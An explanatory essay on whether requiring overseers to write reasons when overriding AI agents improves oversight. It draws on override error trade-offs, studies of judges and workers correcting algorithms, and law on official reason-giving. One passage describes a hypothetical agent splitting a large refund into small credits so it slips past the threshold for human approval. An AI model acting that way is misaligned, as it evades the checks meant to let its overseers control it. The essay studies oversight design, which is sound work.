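# Does requiring written reasons for overriding an AI agent improve human oversight?

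## What counts as an override, and what can a written-reasons rule ask for?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations increasingly apply it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and some also require the person who steps in to write down why. A written-reasons rule is a requirement to record an explanation along with a decision. Government offices, hospitals and police forces had such rules long before AI agents existed. People still disagree about whether the writing improves decisions, makes them worse or has no effect, and the answer may depend on details that differ from rule to rule.

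### Agents, overseers and overrides

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and digital industries, finds no consensus on what an AI agent is, but describes agents as commonly able to plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. The core of such an agent is a language model, which processes its instructions and determines what to do. Tools connect the model to other systems so it can look up an order, change a customer record or make a payment. A wrong payment takes money out of the account straight away, whereas a bad draft does little harm until someone uses it.

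The overseer is the person who can accept, reject, change or stop what an agent proposes or does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and they count everything from correcting one output to retraining the system as intervening. An override is a narrower kind of intervention, in which an overseer rejects, changes, stops or reverses an agent's proposal or action. Flagging a doubtful case to a colleague is an intervention on their list but not yet an override, because the agent's proposal still stands.

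For example, an online retailer might use an AI support agent to handle refunds and account closures. One customer has claimed refunds for six parcels in two months, saying that none of them arrived. The agent checks the order history against the retailer's policy on refund abuse and proposes closing the account. The overseer sees the proposal, a short summary and buttons to approve or reject it.

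Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an agent that answered customers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace. In August 2024, 302 workers supervised its chats while handling other customers themselves. They took over a chat when an algorithm flagged trouble or when they judged it necessary. Only the takeovers that workers started themselves look clearly like overrides, because when the algorithm hands over a chat that the agent could not resolve, the worker may have no proposal to disagree with.

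The retailer's overseer can override the agent in several ways:

- Refuse an approval request. The agent stops and asks before it closes the account, and the overseer rejects the closure. Programmers meet the same moment many times a day, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, describe: a coding agent pauses halfway through a task and asks for permission to run a command.
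- Edit a plan. The agent lists its steps (refuse the latest refund, close the account, email the customer), and the overseer replaces the closure with a month's hold on refunds.
- Interrupt a task. The agent is already cancelling the customer's open orders when the overseer halts it.
- Undo an action. The overseer reopens an account that the agent closed an hour ago. This works only if the agent has not deleted anything that the retailer cannot restore.
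- Shut the agent down. The overseer notices forty closures in one morning and switches the agent off.

The kind of reason an overseer can give depends on the type of override. An overseer who refuses a closure can point to a fact about that customer. One who shuts the agent down is reacting to a pattern across many customers, and may have to act too quickly to write a reason first. Edits are easy to miss. If the retailer's software counts only clicks on "reject", it won't count an override in which the overseer changes a closure to a month's hold.

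System design also determines which decisions reach a person at all. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) separates systems in which people *can* override an output from systems in which an action *requires* human judgement before it goes ahead. Suppose the retailer's agent closes an account after 24 hours unless somebody objects. The overseer then accepts the closure by doing nothing, so there is no step at which a rule could require reasons for accepting it. Thresholds can also keep decisions from reaching a person. In an example from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), company policy sends refunds above a set amount to a person, but an agent could reach the same total through a string of smaller credits that nobody reviews. The paper proposes requiring approval for any action that gives value away, whatever tool the agent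 uses. The override log records what the agent proposed, what the overseer did, when, and any reason given. Without a requirement like the one proposed, it covers only the cases that the threshold sends to a person.

### The four results of a review

Whether an override was good depends on whether the agent was right. In the running example, the agent is right if the customer has been cheating under the retailer's policy, and wrong if, for example, a courier has been losing parcels on that street. The agent's proposal can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or override it, so there are four possible results.

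| | The agent's proposal was right | The agent's proposal was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
| Overseer overrides | Mistaken override | Correct override |

Researchers use a confusing range of names for these cells. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and find that missed errors are usually called "over-reliance" and mistaken overrides "under-reliance". Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call these "undercorrection" and "overcorrection". They measure missed errors as a share of all wrong proposals and mistaken overrides as a share of all right ones.

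The separate bases matter because a plain count of overrides mixes good ones with bad. Suppose an agent proposes 100 closures, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and two overseers each override 14 of them. The first blocks 8 wrong closures and 6 right ones, while the second blocks 2 wrong and 12 right. Their override rates are the same, but the first ends with 92 correct decisions and the second with 80, fewer than the 90 that would come from approving everything.

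Automation bias is a well-known source of missed errors. It is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning, without checking enough. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), which cites a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick for the term, describes it as substituting an automated recommendation for vigilant reasoning. The overseer shows this bias by approving the closure because the agent has written "refund abuse" at the top, or by skipping the courier records because the agent raised no warning about them. A good track record can strengthen the bias. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, ties it to systems that have "performed reliably in the past". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the user's role, and for users who only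 approve, it lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question. The worry has some basis, since 64% of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said that they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review.

### Five choices inside a written-reasons rule

The choice of which decisions trigger the rule most affects who has to write. Under a one-sided rule, the overseer explains overrides but accepts without comment. Under a two-sided rule, the overseer also explains acceptances, whether all of them, a random sample, or only those with high stakes. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark in which one AI model supervises another in a simulated back office, uses a one-sided format. The supervisor returns a single word to let the agent go ahead, but to intervene it must give a one- or two-sentence reason and a replacement action. Because the supervisor is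 a machine, the benchmark cannot show how a person would respond to that imbalance, but many approval screens could easily use the same format.

A written-reasons rule can ask for a ticked box ("I have reviewed this case"), a code from a menu ("insufficient evidence", "policy exception", "other"), or free text. Codes take a second to enter and are easy to count. Free text takes longer but can record the fact that decided the case, such as that four of the six lost parcels went through one depot. Some rules also set a length. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a news report of instructors in Australia who make students keep a "decision log" with 50 to 75 words on each piece of AI output they adopt or reject.

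A reason demanded before an override takes effect can still come after the overseer has decided. If the text box opens once the overseer has clicked "reject", it can at most make them reconsider. A box above the buttons comes earlier, while a form at the end of the shift comes much later, when the overseer may be reconstructing the case from memory. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* requires explanations that record reasoning as it occurred and rejects summaries written afterwards. That standard suits a planned closure but is a poor fit for an emergency stop, because the agent keeps running while the overseer types.

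Written reasons can have different readers, and sometimes nobody reads them. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight that suggest several possible readers: the people who deal with single outputs in real time, the developers who look for trends and redesign the system, and the compliance officers who check that it meets legal and contractual duties. Customers might also read the reasons if they can appeal. In medicine, an "accountable justification" is a prompt in the record system that asks a clinician to explain an order that departs from guidance. Colleagues can see the explanation, so the likely readers are people whose opinion the clinician cares about. The agent can also be the reader. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a review tool in which users rewrite part of an agent's draft and state their reasons, so that the agent's later output comes closer to what they wanted. An overseer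 writing for the agent will probably explain a preference, while one writing for an auditor has more reason to defend the decision.

Finally, a rule can set what happens when a reason is poor. The software may accept any string of characters, or a supervisor may send the entry back. A strict retailer could cancel an override that lacks an adequate reason, so the account closes after all and the burden of proof shifts from the agent to the overseer. Managers can also choose between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability requires overseers to justify how they reached a decision, so someone who checked the courier records and still got it wrong has a defence. With outcome accountability, managers judge them only on how the decision turned out.

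Two retailers could both announce that "overseers must give written reasons for decisions on account closures" and end up with the following rules.

| Choice | Retailer A | Retailer B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Overrides only | All overrides and one in ten acceptances, drawn at random |
| Form | One code from a menu of eight | Two sentences naming the fact that decided the case |
| Timing | By the end of the shift | Before the decision takes effect |
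| Reader | Nobody, unless the customer complains | A senior colleague, every week |
| Poor reason | The software accepts any code | The colleague sends it back, and the override stands meanwhile |

A finding about retailer A's rule may not hold for retailer B's. At retailer A, an overseer who doubts the closure clicks "reject" and picks "other" from a menu some hours later. At retailer B, the same overseer has to name a fact before the rejection takes effect, knows that a colleague will read it, and could have been asked to do the same after clicking "approve".

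### Three expectations about what the rule does

One expectation is that the rule makes people think. Having to write down a reason slows a quick judgement and exposes the lack of a good one. The retailer's overseer starts to type, finds nothing to say except that the customer seems honest, and opens the courier records. Research on cognitive forcing, a related kind of design that interrupts fast acceptance, supports this expectation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, though people preferred the designs that did not do this. If the expectation holds, a two-sided rule should reduce both missed errors and mistaken overrides. A one-sided rule should do less, because an overseer who is about to accept never has to write a reason.

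Another objection is that the rule produces boilerplate, stock wording that satisfies the requirement but gives little information about the case. "Reviewed account history, exception appropriate" fits nearly every override the retailer's staff will make. Decisions then stay the same, the work takes longer, and the log fills with entries that look like evidence of care. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* states the objection this way: "a retrievable statement of reasoning is not retrievable reasoning". Even a sincere entry can mislead, since people may write down a respectable reason that was not the one they acted on.

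The last expectation is that the rule makes people defer to the agent. Beck and colleagues argue that when people check AI-generated labels and one answer carries an additional burden, "such as providing a justification", they are likely to notice and to favour the answer that spares them the work. Pay can strengthen this preference. The Taobao workers earned the same for a chat in the agent's remit whether the agent or a person finished it, so under a one-sided rule they would have earned nothing for the time spent explaining a takeover. Exposure to blame may matter too, because a written override has the overseer's name on it, while an accepted proposal can look like the machine's mistake. Overrides of both kinds should then become rarer and missed errors more common, though if most of an overseer's overrides were mistaken, fewer of them would mean better decisions. This prediction applies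 mainly to one-sided rules, since having to explain every acceptance as well removes most of the difference in effort.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned overseers of a working AI agent to give or not give written reasons. Most of the evidence comes from officials, clinicians, police officers, judges and caseworkers. The closest experiments on agents vary something else. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers in four groups made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, and each group saw different information on screen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares permissions that users write in advance with approval while the agent runs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes a little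 closer because it tests prompts that made people question an AI's plan. People prompted about the plan's assumptions missed fewer errors than people asked what-if questions, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no prompt.

The closest match is the experiment by Tao and colleagues, which tested writing advice, not agents. Each of 129 students received eight AI suggestions for revising a short proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. A randomly chosen half had to justify every acceptance and rejection, and they accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions than the other half. In terms of the five choices, this was a two-sided rule that required free-text reasons before the AI revised the draft. The exercise was anonymous and ungraded, so students faced no penalty for a poor reason.

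## How often are human overrides right, and what would count as an improvement?

A rule that makes overrides rarer can help or harm, depending on how good the prevented overrides would have been. In several settings where researchers have checked, overrides made decisions worse on average, although some overseers were reliably good at overriding.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

The most detailed evidence comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release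 and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released. The researchers could get around this because the city's shift system assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers used their cases to estimate roughly how often such defendants misbehave when free. They then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate as each judge. They matched the rates because a lenient judge would otherwise look careless simply for releasing more people.

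About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of people. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% beat the algorithm. These shares are rough (the standard error on the 69% is 14 points), and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the sample has few judges.

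Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a rule that made everyone override less would have prevented some of the city's best decisions along with many of its worst. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on bail, an influence that few judges would write down as a reason.

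Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, knew the right answers, so they could count correct and mistaken overrides directly. Each of 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI designed to be right 75% of the time. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. The override was mistaken in 20.8% of all trials and correct in 9.7%, so overriding introduced an error more than twice as often as it removed one. People were right in 62% to 67% of trials, depending on what the screen showed, but would have been right in 75% if they had always agreed with the AI.

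The participants had some skill at choosing when to override, making about two mistaken overrides for every correct one. Because the AI was right three times out of four, overriding the same number of trials at random would have produced three mistaken overrides for every correct one. Overriding correctly gets harder as an agent becomes more accurate. If an agent is right 98% of the time, random overriding produces 49 mistakes for each correction.

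An overseer can also be good at spotting differences and still want the wrong thing. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study, led by the European Commission's research centre, in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, but participants followed the two equally often. Most would have earned more by always following the AI they were given.

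The generic AI biased people's choices against women and Italians, and the people overseeing it did not prevent this. People with the fair AI overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, so gender bias shrank but nationality bias did not. In the banking task, the generic AI classified applicants with 92% accuracy and the fair AI with 85%, so an override that seems wrong when judged by loan repayment might seem right when judged by whether it avoids discrimination. An organisation therefore has to choose a standard before it can count correct overrides. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

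### Overseers who added something

These results don't mean that people should stop overriding. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was stronger, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, finds the same overall pattern.

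An overseer who is weaker than the AI on average can still be useful, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), unaided reviewers of court cases did worse than the AI on every requirement they checked, but reviewers working with the AI generally did better than either alone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff at a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the score displayed was wrong. This held even where an override needed a supervisor's approval, which is arguably a bigger obstacle than writing a sentence. People with good grounds for an override may therefore make it even when it takes some extra effort.

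The evidence on AI agents is more limited. In Wang and colleagues' study, Taobao workers took 12.3% of chats over from the agent on their own initiative. Customers in those chats came back with the same problem 3.2 percentage points less often than similar customers served by a person throughout, a difference of borderline statistical significance. That is encouraging, but because the comparison is with human service, it can't show what would have happened if the worker had left the agent alone.

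Other studies suggest that people overseeing agents miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with silent defects. They were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking a computer-using agent missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran a prediction task with 292 people and let only some of them adjust the recommendation they received. Participants were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate. An overall catch rate can therefore hide a low catch rate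 for the most important errors.

### Putting a price on each mistake

To judge a written-reasons rule, an organisation needs to weigh missed errors against mistaken overrides. Suppose a share *e* of an agent's proposed actions are wrong. The overseer catches a share *h* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides a share *f* of the right ones. Each missed error costs *L*, each mistaken override costs *C*, and writing a reason costs *w*. The expected loss per action under a one-sided rule is then

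*e*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *e*)*fC* + *w*[*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

The first term is the loss from wrong actions that overseers fail to block, and the second is the loss from blocking right ones. The third is the time overseers spend explaining overrides, whether right or wrong. Without a rule requiring reasons, *w* is zero. A two-sided rule adds another *w* for each acceptance the overseer has to explain.

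In an invented example, the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. Without a rule, overseers catch 60% of the wrong actions and block 5% of the right ones. With a one-sided rule, they become more reluctant to override, so they catch 50% and block 2%.

| Per 1,000 actions (invented figures) | No rule | One-sided rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 12 | 10 |
| Missed errors | 8 | 10 |
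| Mistaken overrides | 49 | 19.6 |
| All overrides | 61 | 29.6 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 20% | 34% |
| Correct decisions | 943 | 970.4 |

The rule in this table lets two more wrong actions through, but a manager would probably still call it a success because overrides have halved, a larger share of them are correct, and overall accuracy has risen from 94% to 97%. Leaving out writing time, the loss is 8*L* + 49*C* without the rule and 10*L* + 19.6*C* with it. The rule reduces the loss only if two extra missed errors do less harm than 29.4 mistaken overrides, so a missed error must be less than 14.7 times as harmful as a mistaken override.

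If a mistaken override costs $10 in delay and extra handling and a missed error costs $50, requiring written reasons cuts the total loss from $890 to $696. If a missed error costs $500, the rule raises the loss from $4,490 to $5,196. The break-even point is $147 per missed error, or about $132 if writing each reason takes a dollar's worth of staff time.

The trade-off arises because both rates fall in the example. A rule that made overseers think harder could raise *h* while lowering *f*. It would then be worth having however the two kinds of error were weighted, as long as writing the reasons took little time. An experiment by the forecasting researcher Paul Goodwin and a Kentucky bail law, both of which required people to explain departures from a recommendation, offer some evidence on which way the rates move.

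The same calculation can be applied to real data from the used-car experiment. Mistaken overrides fell from 24.2% of trials with the plainest display to 17.0% with the most detailed one, while missed errors rose from 14.1% to 16.1%, so accuracy rose by five points. By these figures, the detailed display is better only if a missed error is less than 3.6 times as bad as a mistaken override. Mishra and colleagues did not ask participants for reasons, and the rise in missed errors could be chance, but the example shows how a gain in accuracy can hide an increase in the kind of mistake that some organisations would care about more.

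### Why rare, costly errors reverse the verdict

With subscripts 0 for no rule and 1 for the rule, and leaving out writing time, the general break-even ratio is

*L*/*C* = (1 − *e*)(*f*₀ − *f*₁) / [*e*(*h*₀ − *h*₁)]

Rarer errors favour the rule if the cost of each error stays the same. If only 2 of the 1,000 actions were wrong and the other rates didn't change, the break-even ratio would rise from 14.7 to about 150, because the overseer would have fewer errors to miss but about as many right actions to block. The conclusion reverses when the cost of an error grows faster than its frequency falls. A refund paid twice might cost the retailer a few times as much as a needless delay, but an agent that deletes the customer database could cost it many thousands of times as much.

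The retailer needs separate catch rates for cheap and expensive errors, because an overall rate doesn't show which errors overseers miss. Suppose that 19 of the 20 wrong actions cost $50 each and the last costs $10,000. The rule still saves $294 by preventing mistaken overrides. If it lowers the catch rate by ten percentage points for every kind of error, the expected extra damage is $1,095, of which $1,000 comes from the one expensive action. In about nine out of ten batches of 1,000, the rule would not change whether the overseer caught that action, and the retailer would save a modest amount. In the tenth, the overseer would miss it because of the rule, and the retailer would lose $10,000. If the rule lowered the catch rate only for the cheap errors, the expected extra damage would be just $95, and the rule would save money overall.

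Measuring both effects would also take time. By a standard power calculation, with the right answer known for every action, the retailer would need about 600 actions with the rule and 600 without to detect a fall in mistaken overrides from 5% to 2%. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 wrong actions on each side. At 20 wrong actions per 1,000, that means more than 19,000 actions with the rule and as many without. The retailer would therefore see the benefit in the first weeks but might not detect the harm until perhaps a year later. Planting known errors among the agent's proposals would shorten the wait, provided overseers treated them like real ones.

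### Limiting overrides instead of explaining them

A manager who wants fewer mistaken overrides can cap the number of overrides instead of asking for reasons. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cap with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company, where an AI system decides how much stock each machine gets. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three policies: no overrides, free overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine.

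When workers could override freely, inventory fell by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. When their overrides were capped, inventory fell by 1.28% and sales did not suffer. Workers under the cap kept about two-thirds of the inventory reduction because they chose better products to override, and the gains were largest among experienced workers. They evidently had some idea which of their overrides were worth most and could act on it without writing down reasons. The experiment had no group that gave written reasons, so it cannot show whether a cap works better than requiring them.

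When overrides are capped, using one now leaves fewer for later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how an ideal caseworker would use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed number of periods. The caseworker should override only when the gain exceeds the value of keeping that override for later. With one override left and two periods to go, that value is the average gain expected from the final period. The caseworker should tend to wait if most gains are modest and a few are enormous, but override early if the gains are all similar. In homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers' departures from the usual assignment peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. That looks like using overrides early, though the paper notes that staffing and intake schedules could also explain it.

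Another option is to block only the overrides that look bad. Managers at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, can lower prices that an algorithm has set. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments in which these changes were ranked by comparing the predicted profit margin under the manager's price and the algorithm's. In the first experiment, blocking changes from the bottom half of the ranking raised profits. In the second, blocking every change had no significant effect on overall profit, because the losses from blocking good changes offset the gains from blocking bad ones. The filter let the company keep using the managers' knowledge of fashion trends while dropping their worst guesses. But it relies on the pricing system's own forecasts, which is tolerable for fashion discounts but much less so when the overseer's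 job is to notice that the system has gone wrong.

Caps have a similar weakness. A worker who has used both overrides on a vending machine may have to leave it with too many cans of one drink. An agent can also make many errors at once, because one bad instruction or corrupted record may affect every case it touches. If the retailer's agent wrongly proposed closing forty accounts in one morning and the overseer had ten overrides a day, thirty honest customers would lose their accounts unless the overseer could still switch the agent off.

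## Why does the law make officials give reasons, and when must they explain a departure from advice?

Officials were departing from advice long before anyone overrode an AI agent. For example, a labour board may overrule the examiner who heard the witnesses, or councillors may approve a stadium against their planning officers' advice. Judges in the United States and England have had to decide when officials must explain such a departure, and what should happen if they don't.

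### What reasons are supposed to do

Having to write reasons may improve the decision itself. Deeks (2020), in a study of the reasons US officials give in secret, cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's remark that judges sometimes find "it won't write", meaning that they have reached a result but the reasons behind it would not hold up if published. Stack's *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test* describes experiments by Jed Stiglitz in which people who had to give reasons followed the law more closely, particularly when they knew that someone would review what they wrote.

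Reasons can also constrain later decisions. Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995) starts from the observation that a reason is usually broader than the decision it supports. Suppose the retailer's overseer keeps the customer's account open because four of the six lost parcels went through one depot. The next customer who lost parcels at that depot has the same claim, and an overseer who closes that account will have to explain how the two cases differ. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, counts this commitment among the main benefits of reasons and adds that they let observers check whether an official treats people equally. Stack notes that Stiglitz's experiments did not test whether reasons constrain anyone in this way. The reasons in an override log will presumably constrain later decisions only if somebody compares the entries.

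*Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) argues that officials owe an explanation to the people their decisions affect, a purpose that has little to do with accuracy. On this view, officials who use power over people without explaining it treat them as "a mere object of the law or political power", whereas officials who give reasons treat them as able to judge the decision for themselves. The EU's code of good administrative behaviour, which Mashaw discusses, similarly requires officials to give reasons for decisions that may adversely affect a private person, and they may not rely on "brief or vague grounds". A one-sided rule at the retailer would do nearly the opposite, because the overseer would give no reasons for accepting the agent's proposal, the decision that makes the customer lose the account.

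Courts mostly say that officials must give reasons because a reviewer can't check a decision without knowing its basis. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway route through a park in Memphis without recording why. As Mashaw recounts, the Supreme Court refused to rely on statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit, and it sent the case back for an inquiry in which they might have to testify. Under an older decision, courts don't normally question officials about their thinking if those officials gave reasons at the time. Officials who want to avoid testifying therefore have a good motive to record their reasons promptly.

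### When American agencies must explain themselves

The rule against late reasons goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), which held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the managers of a utility company from converting shares they bought while the company was reorganising, because it believed that settled court rules about managers' duties forbade the purchases. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers offered better grounds, drawn from the Commission's experience with such companies, but the Court would not consider them because the Commission had not acted on them.

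After the managers won, the Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result for the reasons its lawyers had been offering, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. A duty to state the real grounds can thus improve the explanation without changing the decision.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger decision. In 2017 the acting head of the department ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people from deportation, all of whom had been brought to the country as children. She relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was unlawful. After a judge asked for a fuller explanation, her successor wrote a memo that added new policy reasons. The Court refused to consider them. The department could elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision for new reasons, but it could not add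 new reasons to the old decision. The Court then found the original explanation inadequate, because the acting head had not considered ending benefits such as work permits while keeping the protection from deportation, or how far people had come to rely on the programme. Eidelson, a Harvard law professor who acted for some of the challengers, argues that requiring a reasoned explanation supports political as well as legal checks on the executive.

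In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US road safety agency also lost because it had failed to consider an alternative. It had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, arguing that most carmakers would choose belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. But it had never discussed requiring airbags alone. In a line that Mashaw quotes, the Court said the agency had "submitted no reasons at all" on that option. The Court also asked for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choices made", a phrase Deeks cites. By this standard, an overseer who closed a customer's account would have to explain both why the customer looked dishonest and why a month's hold on refunds was not enough.

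Neither case makes a departure suspicious in itself, and neither does *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The FCC, which regulates broadcasting, had for years taken no action over isolated swear words on television, but then began to treat them as indecent. Broadcasters wanted the Court to examine a change of policy more strictly than a new policy, and it refused by five votes to four. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that these are better than the reasons for the old one. It must explain the change in more detail when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy.

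The closest American parallel to an override is *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951). A company had dismissed an employee who testified at a hearing of the National Labor Relations Board. The Board's hearing examiner listened to the witnesses and concluded that the company had not dismissed him for testifying. The Board read the same record, disagreed, and ordered the company to take him back.

The Supreme Court held that the Board could disagree with the examiner without showing that the examiner had clearly erred. But a court deciding whether the evidence supported the Board had to count the examiner's contrary report as part of that evidence. The report counted most where the case turned on whether to believe a witness, because the examiner had watched the witnesses and the Board had not. The appeal court reconsidered the case on this basis and ruled against the Board. Rejecting the examiner's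 advice made the Board's decision harder to defend, especially on questions the examiner was better placed to judge, but it did not create a separate duty to give written reasons.

### Councillors who reject their officers' advice

English law starts with a less demanding rule. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, though a statute may impose such a duty and courts may add one where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), prisoners serving life for murder challenged how the Home Secretary fixed the minimum time they would spend in prison. Judges recommended a period, and the Home Secretary could choose another. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had to show "how his mind is working", including by explaining any departure from the judges' recommendation. This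 is a duty to explain an override, but the advice came from judges and the decision determined the minimum time someone would spend in prison.

In planning decisions, a council's professional officers write a report on each significant application and recommend an answer, and a committee of elected councillors then votes. Legislation has long required reasons for refusing permission. From 2003 until the government dropped the requirement in 2013, councils also had to summarise their reasons for granting it. After that, neighbours who objected to a grant had to argue that the common law, the rules judges develop through cases, still required an explanation.

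In *Oakley v. South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), officers had advised the council's planning committee to refuse a football stadium on Green Belt land, where national policy strongly discourages building. The committee approved it without giving reasons, and the record did not show how the councillors had answered the officers' objections. The Court of Appeal held that the committee should have given reasons. It relied partly on the rejected advice, and also on the conflict with the council's own development plan, the protected status of the land, and the lasting effect on people nearby.

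Later that year the Supreme Court decided *Dover District Council v. CPRE Kent*. A developer wanted to build more than 500 homes in a protected landscape near Dover. The council's officers recommended a smaller scheme that would spare the most sensitive part of the site, and advised that it would still be financially viable. The committee approved the full number. Here, regulations on projects that need an environmental assessment required the committee to give reasons whether or not it followed the advice. Because it departed from the advice, its reasons had to explain why it rejected the officers' view of the damage and of the smaller scheme. The minutes did not do this adequately, so the Court cancelled the permission.

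The judges also discussed when the common law would require reasons even if no regulation did, although they did not need to settle that to decide the case. They had in mind permissions granted both against officers' advice and despite substantial public opposition, for projects that are major departures from the development plan or another important policy. Neither court held that rejecting an adviser's recommendation is enough by itself to require reasons.

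The officers' advice mattered partly because it put reasons on file. When a committee follows its officers, a reader can usually find the reasoning in their report. When it rejects their advice, the only reasoned document on file argues for the opposite result. The extra duty to explain a rejection fills that gap, and it doesn't presume that the officers were right. An AI agent's summary could serve the same purpose as the officers' report, so an overseer who accepts a closure might fairly rely on it, but only if it gives reasons specific enough to check. If the agent has written just "refund abuse", accepting the closure leaves no more reasoning on file than an unexplained override would.

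### Does the duty slow officials down?

The standard complaint about American reason-giving is that it "ossifies" government. If courts strike down rules because the explanation missed something, agencies will spend years answering every possible objection, write for judges instead of the public, and avoid making rules where they can. Mashaw calls this an "ironic, unintended consequence" of judges' restraint, because judges who ask for more explanation instead of ruling on the policy itself may seriously impede regulation. He cites his own research with David Harfst on the road safety agency. After a series of defeats in court, the agency moved away from setting standards for new cars and towards recalling defective ones, which needed much less justification. English judges have had a similar worry. In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Oakley*, Sales agreed with the result but warned against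 burdening planning authorities and delaying their decisions.

Jason and Susan Yackee tested the complaint in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using rules that the US Department of the Interior made between 1950 and 1990. If ossification were severe, the department should have made fewer rules, and taken longer over them, as courts became stricter from the late 1960s. They found little sign of this, as the department kept issuing many rules and finished most of them reasonably quickly. Their earlier study of many agencies from the 1980s onwards also found that procedural requirements did not generally hold rules back.

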